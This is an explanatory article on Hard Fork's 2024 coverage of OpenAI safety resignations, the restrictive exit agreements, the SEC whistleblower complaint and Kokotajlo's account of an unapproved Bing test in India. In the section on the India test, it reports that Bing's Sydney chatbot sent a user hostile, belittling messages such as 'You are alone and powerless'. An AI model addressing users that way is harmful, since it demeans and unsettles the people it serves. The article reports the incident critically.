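# Hard Fork on the 2024 OpenAI safety departures and the "right to warn" letter

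## Hard Fork and the departures from OpenAI in May 2024

In May and June 2024, several people who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, left or publicly explained why they had left. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety research team with him, resigned within hours of each other, and OpenAI closed the team. Journalists obtained the papers that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign. In early June, a group of current and former employees published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about risks from AI. The New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* covered these events as they happened, and one of its hosts, Kevin Roose, broke the story of the letter in the newspaper.

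Roose, then a technology columnist at the Times, made the show with Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer and worked on the podcast as an independent contractor. Roose's *Leaving The Times* dates the launch to October 2022. ChatGPT came out a few weeks later, and Newton (2026) writes in *What was Hard Fork?* that understanding AI was the show's organising principle for most of its run. The pair planned to stop in August 2026, but the episode notes for The New York Times' *Hard Fork* date their last episode to 18 September. The Times has continued the show with a guest host, Max Read, while Roose and Newton have started their own AI show, as Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR*. The hosts had one conflict of interest in 2024 and another later. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023; Newton says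 in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics* that the hosts don't know the paper's legal strategy and have no influence over it. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but according to Platformer's *Ethics policy* he started there in January 2025, more than six months after the coverage described here.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board still controlled the business when ChatGPT made it famous. OpenAI's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. Sutskever, a board member, voted with the majority. The directors said they had lost faith in Altman but gave almost no details. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and its chief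 executive, Satya Nadella, quickly negotiated Altman's return, as Hetzner (2024) recounts in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*. Sutskever apologised for his part. Altman later regained a seat on the board. Sutskever kept his title but hardly appeared in public again until he left.

Sutskever and Leike had led the Superalignment team since July 2023, studying how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem and pledged it 20% of the company's existing computing resources. The pledge mattered because this research requires experiments on large models, and those experiments compete for the scarce chips that a company also needs to train its next model and serve its customers. The share of chips a company gives to the research is therefore a fair rough measure of how much it wants the research.

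### Two farewells

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous", endorsed Altman, Brockman and the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". He said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally and that he would share details later. Leike announced his own departure later that day, writing only "I resigned."

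On 17 May Leike explained the resignation in a series of posts on X, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. Leike said a long disagreement with OpenAI's leadership over the company's core priorities had reached a breaking point. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," Leike wrote. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a LessWrong post updated as events unfolded, quotes more of the thread. Leike wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and listed security, monitoring, robustness against attack and effects on society among the neglected subjects. Leike also wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

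Leike saw the disagreement and the team's trouble getting chips firsthand, and colleagues seem to have respected him. Carroll Wainwright, a researcher still at OpenAI, wrote that nobody there had pushed harder to make AGI safe. Leike's posts are therefore good evidence that the head of the company's most ambitious safety project thought leadership was neglecting safety, and had told them so well before leaving. They are much weaker evidence about particular conduct, because Leike gave no figures, named no decision, and did not allege that OpenAI had released a model it should have held back. He may be right about leadership's priorities, but people who lose an argument over resources generally think the winners have the wrong priorities.

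Sutskever's farewell is harder to use as evidence because OpenAI's exit agreement at the time included a nondisparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Where such clauses are standard, praise from departing employees reveals little about what they think. Taken at face value, the farewell contradicts Leike's account, since Sutskever had run the same team and professed confidence in the leadership Leike was criticising. Sutskever also did not explain in it why he was endorsing Altman six months after voting to remove him.

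OpenAI did not respond when Hetzner asked for comment on 15 May. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that the company had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research. On 18 May, Altman and Brockman posted a response to Leike, which the LessWrong post dismisses as not really saying anything. Altman also posted a more specific statement that day about the exit agreements. Folding the team's work into other groups could in principle have spread safety research more widely through the company, but it also meant that no group now had both its own leaders and a published claim on a fifth of the chips.

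### How much computing power the team received

Of Leike's complaints, reporters could test the one about computing power. Someone on the team told TechCrunch, as quoted in the LessWrong post, that OpenAI had often refused the team's requests and that this had blocked its work. On 21 May, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited sources who said that the company had never delivered what it promised.

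Almost two years later, in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. It found that the team had received 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. Farrow and Marantz discussed the investigation with Roose and Newton on *Hard Fork* on 10 April, and with the law professor Kate Klonick in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026).

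If that is right, the gap is very large, and all three reports point the same way. However, they may share some of their sources, because the reports of May 2024 relied on unnamed people and the team was small. The percentages may also not measure the same thing. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had in mid-2023, with a four-year goal attached, while 1–2% could be a share of everything it was running at some later date. If OpenAI's total had grown tenfold in between, 2% of the new total would equal 20% of the old one. Growth that fast within the team's ten months seems unlikely, and it would not explain the refused requests, but the summary does not specify the total or the period. OpenAI could also have argued that most of the four years still lay ahead, though that argument became difficult to sustain once it dissolved the team.

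Neither the resignations nor the computing shortfall can settle whether OpenAI's executives meant the pledge when they made it. Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about this within days of the resignations. One called Superalignment "safety-washing", a commitment that OpenAI would honour only so long as it did not slow the race for more capable systems. Another thought it more likely that OpenAI contained factions, and that the one around Sutskever and Leike had won the team in an internal bargain, then lost power after the failed attempt to remove Altman. This commenter reasoned that a pure publicity exercise would have courted policymakers, most of whom had never heard of the team, and would not have produced specialised research papers. The first commenter replied that the difference hardly matters if the faction in charge can close the work whenever it likes. That reply seems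 correct for judging what OpenAI did, but the difference matters a lot for judging whether its executives were sincere.

### The "Safety Vibe Check"

*Hard Fork* dealt with the turmoil in three consecutive episodes:

- **24 May 2024.** The main OpenAI story was Scarlett Johansson, who had refused to lend her voice to ChatGPT and then heard a similar one in the product. The show notes from The New York Times also link to an article on the leaked exit documents, and Roose mentioned a week later that the hosts had discussed Sutskever's and Leike's departures.
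- **31 May 2024.** The New York Times' *Google Eats Rocks, a Win for A.I. Interpretability and Safety Vibe Check* ended with a segment on the state of AI safety.
- **7 June 2024.** After an interview with Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, came a segment that The New York Times' *Hard Fork* listing calls "An OpenAI Whistle-Blower Speaks Out". The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in April.

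The 31 May segment contains the hosts' fullest reaction to the departures before they had an insider to question. It opened with Newton's account of getting early access to GPT-4o's new voice features and losing it after about 40 minutes of use. OpenAI told him it had withdrawn access for safety reasons and did not elaborate. Roose guessed that the company had thought the assistant nearly ready for the public and then decided it needed more time. The episode is equally consistent with rushed product releases and with working safety checks.

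Newton then argued that the people who removed Altman had seriously damaged their own cause. Because the old board refused to explain itself in any detail, he said, the whole AI safety movement came out of November 2023 discredited, looking like nerds who were scared of a ghost. The board's silence left others to speculate. Hetzner describes how "What did Ilya see?" became a catchphrase among people in AI, on the theory that Sutskever had seen some alarming breakthrough.

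Two former directors who had voted to fire Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, prompted the complaint by finally speaking publicly. They had published an article in The Economist on why they thought OpenAI's governance had failed, and Toner had made more specific charges in a podcast interview. In Roose's retelling, she said Altman did not tell the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, did not tell it that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and on several occasions gave it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. After years of this, Toner said, the four directors who voted against Altman concluded that they could not believe what he told them.

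The hosts spent most of their time on ChatGPT. Newton observed that the board of an ordinary start-up would have been delighted to discover that its chief executive had released a hugely successful product without telling them. But OpenAI existed to manage such releases carefully, and Newton took Altman's failure to tell the board to mean that Altman did not really think of himself as working for a nonprofit. That is a lot to infer from one omission. Roose allowed that OpenAI might not have expected ChatGPT to become so popular, which would make the omission look more like carelessness, but he still thought the board deserved an email.

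Toner's account is better evidence about OpenAI's conduct than Leike's posts in one respect, because it describes specific events and a director knows first-hand what the board was told. But she was also defending a decision that had gone badly for her, and OpenAI disputed her version. Roose read out a sentence in which Bret Taylor, the new chairman of the board, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject. Newton thought this was an insane thing to say, and it didn't address any of her specific claims. Most of those claims concern candour. Only the one about safety processes bears directly on whether OpenAI was handling its technology dangerously, and it was the vaguest as the hosts relayed it.

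This also strengthens Newton's complaint. If Toner had said in November that the chief executive kept important facts from the board, the public would have argued about honesty and oversight, which people can judge without any opinion on superintelligence. Newton recognised that the directors may have feared a lawsuit or retaliation, but thought that they had a right to tell the truth and should have used it. He thought that speaking up would have spared the safety movement six months of looking foolish, though he did not believe it would have kept Altman out.

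The hosts were less precise when they summarised the resignations. Roose said that Sutskever and Leike had both left with concerns about OpenAI's approach to safety. Leike had said so, but Sutskever, in his only public statement, had said close to the opposite. Newton said the Superalignment team had disbanded because its members thought the company did not take safety seriously, whereas Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI dissolved it. Both hosts may have been right about the motives, but their summaries made the public record sound more uniform than it was.

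They then turned to OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee, which would make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions across all the company's projects. OpenAI had announced the committee along with the news that it was training the successor to GPT-4. Its members included Altman, Taylor and two other directors, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Newton remarked that the company had to do something after losing its safety team, and that forming a committee is what corporations traditionally do. He expected some good-faith work from it and, eventually, a published report, but thought the fate of the previous team was reason enough for scepticism. Roose objected that a committee with Altman as one of its most senior members would not reassure anyone who already doubted his commitment to safety. This is a strong point even without inside information, because the chief executive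 would be helping to review decisions for which he was responsible. Nobody could know in the committee's first week whether it would restrain anything in practice.

Toward the end, Roose widened the discussion beyond OpenAI. Google DeepMind had published a framework for keeping its most powerful models from causing harm. Sixteen companies had made voluntary safety pledges at a summit in Seoul. The new US AI Safety Institute had set out its strategy and recruited well-known researchers. California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which would require safety testing of very large models and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Roose asked Newton whether he felt safer about AI than he had a year before.

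Newton mostly did not feel reassured. He said it helped that governments were taking AI safety seriously. But he noted that OpenAI, which had once promised to move slowly and cautiously, was now racing, and that its Superalignment team was gone. He also had no idea what the next model would be able to do, and each previous generation had been a big jump.

Roose was somewhat more hopeful. He accepted the criticism of OpenAI but was pleasantly surprised by how fast governments and international bodies had moved on a subject that, not long before, had seemed to interest only effective altruists, a few reporters and some science fiction fans. Earlier in the episode, Anthropic researcher Josh Batson had explained new work on seeing what happens inside a language model, and Roose said this had also lifted his mood slightly. But he added that his "P(doom)", his rough estimate of the chance that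 AI ends in catastrophe, had barely moved. He thought institutions would be nervous if the companies really were close to a world-changing breakthrough, so he also took the activity that encouraged him as a sign that the next models would be very powerful.

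## The exit agreements and what the leaked documents showed

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike posted his criticism, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper (2024) published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, which offered an explanation for why so few other former employees were talking. Piper had seen OpenAI's exit agreement. It barred signers from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned. Five days later, Piper published a second report in Vox, drawing on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and posted the most important ones in full.

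The leaked documents are better evidence than Leike's posts because anyone can read the terms without having to trust a former employee's judgement of OpenAI's priorities.

### How the agreements worked

OpenAI was a private company, so its employees could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. They held units in a holding company called Aestas and could sell them only when OpenAI arranged a sale, known as a tender offer. Equity often made up most of what they expected to earn. The 2024 exit papers from OpenAI (2024) show the process:

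1. **Before leaving.** The employee had accepted equity under a grant agreement that required departing staff to sign a "release of claims". Ordinarily that means a promise not to sue over past events, so a new employee had little reason to expect a ban on criticism.
2. **On resigning.** The employee received a letter saying that they had to sign the release within 60 days to keep their vested units.
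3. **The release itself.** OpenAI supplied the text, which expired if the employee did not sign within seven days. Besides giving up legal claims, the employee promised not to disparage the company and to keep the terms secret.
4. **In return.** The employee kept their vested units. OpenAI offered nothing else.
5. **After signing.** If OpenAI could establish a breach, it could take the equity back and recover its legal costs.

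OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for the holding company. A departing employee's units fell to zero unless they delivered a general release within 60 days, and the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". That wording let OpenAI tie equity to silence, because it could put a nondisparagement clause into the release and treat anyone who objected to the clause as having delivered no release.

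The bargain was very one-sided, since most departing employees were being offered only what they already had. Companies often pay departing staff for promises of this kind, and OpenAI made such an offer to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher it had fired. *OpenAI #8*, thezvi's newsletter about the dispute, relays Aschenbrenner's account that he could have had close to $1 million in unvested equity if he signed, but he refused.

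The nondisparagement clause had no end date and no exception for true statements. It covered OpenAI's officers, directors and investors as well as the company. But it applied to derogatory statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", which leaves its scope somewhat open to argument. Beth Barnes, who signed the release and now works at the evaluation group METR, wrote that she had assumed it did not cover reasonable or factual criticism.

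The secrecy clause is also slightly narrower on paper than in Piper's description. The published release required signers to hide its terms from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but did not explicitly require them to hide that the release existed. In practice the difference was small. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and signed an older version, received an email releasing him from the nondisparagement clause. He worried that telling anyone would reveal that the clause had existed, so he wrote back to ask for permission.

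OpenAI also pushed people to sign quickly. When one departing employee asked for another week to review the papers, a representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days, according to Vox. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity", and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Under the papers, equity depended on signing a release within 60 days, so someone who let the first one expire still had several weeks to sign another. But the seven-day limit left little time to find a lawyer, and a person with most of their savings at stake might well not have noticed that the two deadlines were different.

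One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. In its next set of papers, OpenAI warned that he would be shut out of future tender offers if he did not sign. He would keep his units but might be unable to sell them for years. The Aestas rules supported this threat by letting OpenAI decide who could take part in each sale.

The same rules gave OpenAI other ways to act against a former employee. It could buy back their units at any time for "fair market value". It could also cancel the units of someone whose continued membership it judged, in good faith, to be materially adverse to the company's interests. Dropping the 60-day rule would have left both powers in place.

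OpenAI might not have been able to enforce these terms. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who later represented a group of former employees without charge, told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, which a company cannot withhold to obtain a new promise. Barnes also received legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable. But the threat could work even if it was legally weak, because a signer who challenged it faced private arbitration and would have to pay OpenAI's legal fees if they lost.

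### Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-documented case of someone who refused. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence in how OpenAI would handle AGI. According to Roose's June article in the Times, which the NZ Herald republished, he put his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and was prepared to forfeit it all. In a statement on 4 June, he said the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI had made clear that he would lose it after 60 days.

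He had already given a rough proportion on the forum LessWrong, where a user called simeon_c had suggested that donors compensate him. Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. Asked what he meant, he clarified that for every $85 given up, the family would have $15 left. Combining the two figures gives:

- total net worth, including the equity: $1.7 million ÷ 0.85 = $2.0 million
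- net worth without it: $2.0 million − $1.7 million = $0.3 million

So refusing would have left the family with about $300,000, or less if the share was above 85%. This figure is approximate because Kokotajlo said it was unclear how to value the units, and he may not have used the same valuation both times.

The notes to Kokotajlo's Hard Fork episode, *A Conversation With Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada* (2024), say that he risked "almost $2 million in equity". This seems to be rounded up from the $1.7 million that Roose had reported that same week and that Gazetteer SF used when describing the interview.

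Kokotajlo appears to have kept his equity. He left in April, so the 60 days could not have run out before 31 May, and by 22 May OpenAI had promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed. According to thezvi, Lessig wrote in June of the "restoration" of Kokotajlo's equity, but given these dates, OpenAI had probably never cancelled it. Kokotajlo still expected to lose the money when he made his decision, and had no reason to think that the company would reverse itself. Keeping the equity also did not guarantee that he could sell it.

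### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI first responded on 17 May, saying it had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper that this changed the policy as they understood it. When she asked about this, a spokesperson answered only that the statement "reflects reality".

On 18 May, Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about potential equity cancellation. He repeated that OpenAI had never used it and said it should not have been there. He called this "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai" and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier. He blamed himself for the delay.

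On 22 May OpenAI promised to drop the nondisparagement clause from its exit papers. It also said it was releasing former employees from the clause, unless the clause bound both sides. Piper called this a huge step forward from Altman's apology, but also wanted OpenAI to promise not to exclude anyone from tender offers for criticising it or refusing to sign.

OpenAI seems to have largely kept its word on the releases. Piper later wrote that about half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with all confirmed they had been released, and that she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and been left out, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier sometimes had to ask. Some emails released the recipient outright, while others said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is a weaker commitment. Barnes noted that the original agreement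 could be changed only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal force of an email was unclear.

According to Piper, Sutskever was among the people with mutual agreements. His warm farewell to OpenAI was therefore as hard to interpret after the releases as before.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell equity in tender offers "at the same price" wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. But CNBC reported that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell only up to $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI was describing the price and CNBC the amount that could be sold.

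### What the signatures establish

The leaked documents don't contradict OpenAI's claim that it never took back vested equity. But much of the complaint was that the threat of losing equity could make departing employees sign, even if OpenAI never carried it out.

The claim that Altman did not know is harder to accept. His signature appears three times in the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023, which contains both the 60-day cancellation rule and the clause giving OpenAI control over tender offers. Vox asked OpenAI how these clauses could have got into the document without his knowledge, and the company did not answer directly.

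Still, Altman's signature is weak proof that he read the document. The cancellation clause is on page 51 of a dense legal agreement, and chief executives sign many things their lawyers give them. The clause also mentions only a general release, so he could have read it without learning that the release banned criticism. But his apology was specifically about equity cancellation, which the clause provides for. The most charitable reading is that he had forgotten the clause or never noticed it, and did not know that staff were using it to pressure departing employees. In that case, he had approved a severe power over his employees without paying it much attention.

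Kwon's position is more awkward. The two-page letter setting the 60-day deadline names him as general counsel and states the requirement in one plain sentence. Vox reported that Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice-president in charge of personnel, had signed it. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. It is difficult to see how the company's top lawyer could have been unaware of the rule until April 2024, though he may not have thought about its effect combined with the nondisparagement clause.

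The timing also makes it unclear how far the fix had got before Vox published. If Kwon's "month ago" is right, OpenAI noticed the problem in about mid-April, around when Kokotajlo left. Yet Kokotajlo still believed in mid-May that he had given up his equity. The company may have been rewriting the form for future leavers, as Altman said it was, but it had evidently not told Kokotajlo, who had the most to lose. He thought OpenAI had changed course only under public pressure.

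A later accusation bears on the credibility of Altman's denial. In April 2025, according to Fortune (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of and involvement in company practices. Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and his statement alone does not establish what Altman knew in 2023.

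The papers contain even less about safety. They show that OpenAI made criticism expensive, which is a good reason not to treat former employees' silence as approval, but not that any particular person was hiding a particular danger. Barnes wrote that financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and that other things did more to suppress criticism, including confidentiality agreements and AI companies' informal power over researchers who want to work with them. Kokotajlo had refused the exit agreement but was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he made when he joined OpenAI. People released from the nondisparagement clause could say that they distrusted the company, but they were not necessarily free to explain why.

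*Hard Fork* did not break the story. The New York Times's notes for the 24 May episode link to Piper's second report but do not otherwise mention the exit agreements. The agreements became a larger part of the podcast's coverage two weeks later, when Kokotajlo was a guest.

### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes their follow-up letter of 1 July, which asked the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to enforce the agency's rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators. The letter became public on 13 July, when *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), by the law firm Kohn, Kohn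 & Colapinto, called the contracts illegal.

According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, the whistleblowers' main allegations were that the agreements required employees to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and made them give up any government reward for doing so.

The leaked 2024 release clearly supports the second allegation. It required signers to waive any money they might receive from an agency's case, and the SEC uses such awards to encourage people to come forward. The release is mostly evidence against the first allegation. It required the chief operating officer's written consent for disclosing proprietary information, but it also expressly allowed signers to give information to any state or federal agency. The whistleblowers may have been referring to other contracts, since their letter also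 covered employment agreements. Law360 could not immediately tell whether the terms they objected to were still in force.

Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but Washington Post reporters could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). On 1 August the Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling employees' disclosures to regulators. None of that summer's coverage reports an outcome.

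## Insider testimony in Roose's article and the Kokotajlo interview

Roose's article, "OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance", appeared in the Times on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI promised to drop the nondisparagement clause. In it, several former employees criticised the company on the record. Leike had already complained about OpenAI's priorities in general terms, and the leaked papers had shown how the company discouraged criticism, but Roose's sources gave an inside account of how OpenAI handled safety. Most of the detail came from Kokotajlo, and how much weight it deserves depends on whether he saw a thing happen, heard about it from others or was predicting it.

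### What Kokotajlo and Saunders saw

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and the company asked him to forecast AI progress. He told Roose that in 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety", meaning that OpenAI should spend more time and money guarding against AI's risks instead of rushing to improve its models. He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed.

Kokotajlo took part in that conversation, so he is a direct witness to what Altman told him. Whether anything changed afterwards is more a matter of judgement. The Superalignment team, as OpenAI announced it that July, was close to what Kokotajlo wanted. But if OpenAI gave it only a small fraction of the promised computing power, his description was more accurate than the announcement.

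In his resignation email of April 2024, Kokotajlo told his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," he wrote, adding that he feared the company was rushing forward and rationalising what it did. The email is useful because it shows that he held these criticisms before the public row began and they became popular in May, though it does not show that they were correct.

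Kokotajlo also said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the deployment safety board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. The board was a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to review new models for major risks before release. This was his own observation, but delay is a crude measure of a review, because someone outside the board can see whether a launch slips but not whether the reviewers got a problem fixed in time for the planned date.

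Some later evidence suggests that the reviewers did not approve everything. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey described one case in a 2025 book on OpenAI. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If that is right, the committee could withhold approval, but the directors could not rely on Altman to tell them when it had.

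William Saunders, a research engineer who left in February 2024, objected to OpenAI's general approach to releases. He told Roose that he had not signed up for an attitude of "put things out into the world and see what happens", with fixes left until afterwards. Saunders could judge that attitude firsthand, but he gave Roose no example of a product that OpenAI should have held back.

There is also a serious argument for the practice he disliked. In February 2023, Roose had a long and disturbing conversation with Bing's new chatbot, which called itself Sydney. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told him that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott may well be right about some of them, but the argument holds only if the company notices the problems that appear in public and acts on them before releasing the product more widely.

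OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its safety record, believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk" and agreed that debate was crucial. Held also pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline for employees. These statements did not address Kokotajlo's conversation with Altman or his account of the safety board, so Roose's readers had only Kokotajlo's version of both. OpenAI's silence was not an admission, since a company can have good reasons not to discuss private conversations with a former employee.

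### The Bing test in India

Microsoft outright denied one of Kokotajlo's claims, which concerned a test of its Bing search engine. In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without the deployment safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version more broadly.

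Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, disputed this, saying the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

Reporters could already confirm part of the story in June 2024, because the chatbot's strange behaviour was on public record. Fortune (2023) had described how a user in India named Gupta received a stream of hostile replies months before Sydney unsettled Roose. "You are alone and powerless," the chatbot wrote, and it called sharing screenshots futile. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the same exchange had been in a public support thread since 23 November 2022. He suspected that nobody on the relevant Microsoft teams had seen the thread, because it was too weird for anyone to report to their superiors. For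 Kokotajlo's account to be right, other reports must have reached the safety board.

It was impossible to tell from the hostile replies which model had produced them. Microsoft had called its chatbot Sydney for several years, and told Semafor in 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models". So a rude chatbot called Sydney could have been running on a model much older than GPT-4. But that statement was about how the tests began, and didn't specify which model Microsoft was running two years later.

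Shaw's date for the first release was also compatible with an earlier test. In March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been using GPT-4 for the past five weeks (Fortune, 2023). That period covered the preview that opened in early February, and Microsoft's statement did not rule out an earlier trial with a smaller group.

His mention of a "predecessor" to the safety board doesn't quite match a Microsoft policy document, which dates the joint board's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models that went through them. The difference may only be in the name. Either way, the companies had a joint review process by 2022 that Microsoft could have bypassed.

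Later reporting contradicted Microsoft's denial. Hagey states as fact that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and adds that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors. Farrow and Marantz published a fuller account in The New Yorker in April 2026, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, an instalment of the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Tasha McCauley heard of the test from an employee, who stopped her as she left a board meeting to ask about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said that it "just was kind of completely ignored".

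The passage alone doesn't make clear which model was tested, because it refers to an early version of ChatGPT, not GPT-4. But Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

It is less clear when Microsoft changed its answer. Madhyamam Online places the confirmation after The New Yorker's investigation, but quotes no new statement and names no spokesperson. An earlier date would fit Hagey's account, which was already definite about the model. Microsoft may have given the Times a correction as early as 2024, and later reporters may have repeated it. The NZ Herald version of Roose's article still carries Shaw's denial, but newspapers often don't update syndicated articles, so this is weak evidence about whether the Times updated its own version.

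Kokotajlo's colleagues were right about the choice of model, despite Microsoft's categorical denial. Shaw did not necessarily lie, since a spokesperson also depends on what other people tell him. Two separate investigations now support Kokotajlo's secondhand account of the missing approval. Some of the people behind it had reasons to think badly of Altman: Hilton had signed the open letter with Kokotajlo, and McCauley had voted to fire Altman. Microsoft had no such motive, so its confirmation is the best single piece of evidence, although it seems to cover only the model.

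The episode is weaker evidence against OpenAI than against Microsoft, which ran the test and, according to Madhyamam Online, did so after OpenAI had advised against it. The charge against OpenAI is that the joint board apparently let the matter drop afterwards and Altman did not raise it with the directors. Madhyamam Online also reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. That might excuse Altman if he still did not know when he briefed the board, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test.

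The known harm was minor, mostly bizarre and abusive messages. The case is important because it is a bad example of learning from release. Microsoft had evidence from real users months before the public launch, and Sydney still behaved the same way with Roose in February 2023. Kokotajlo feared that this kind of failure would do much more harm with later models.

### The interview of 7 June

Three days after the article, Kokotajlo appeared on *Hard Fork* in a 75-minute episode that also featured Trudeau. The show notes describe the conversation as one of his first public interviews, about why he had risked his equity to warn of what he called a reckless culture inside OpenAI. The reading list includes Roose's article, an investigation of Altman's personal investments, and Newton's sceptical Platformer column, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

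Kokotajlo spoke to Roose for both the article and the interview in the same week, so agreement between the two would show mainly that he was consistent. Independent support for the article had to come from other people with their own knowledge of the events, as it later did for the India test.

In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) about an exodus of researchers from OpenAI. Fortune reported that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He had left in April, so he presumably relied on former colleagues for anything more recent. His explanation also cannot apply to everyone who left, since OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner. But the headcount is easier to check than a complaint about culture, and it suggests that Leike's dissatisfaction was not unusual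 among the people doing this work.

### Kokotajlo's forecasts

Roose's article reported that in June 2024 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. In his previous job, at an AI safety organisation, he had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050, but he brought the date forward as he saw how fast the technology was improving.

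These numbers explain why Kokotajlo found OpenAI's conduct so alarming, but they are not evidence of what the company did. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could still believe everything he said about the India test. Roose noted that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that critics accuse of promoting doomsday scenarios. Those ties are a reason to examine the forecasts carefully, but they have little bearing on whether Microsoft skipped a review.

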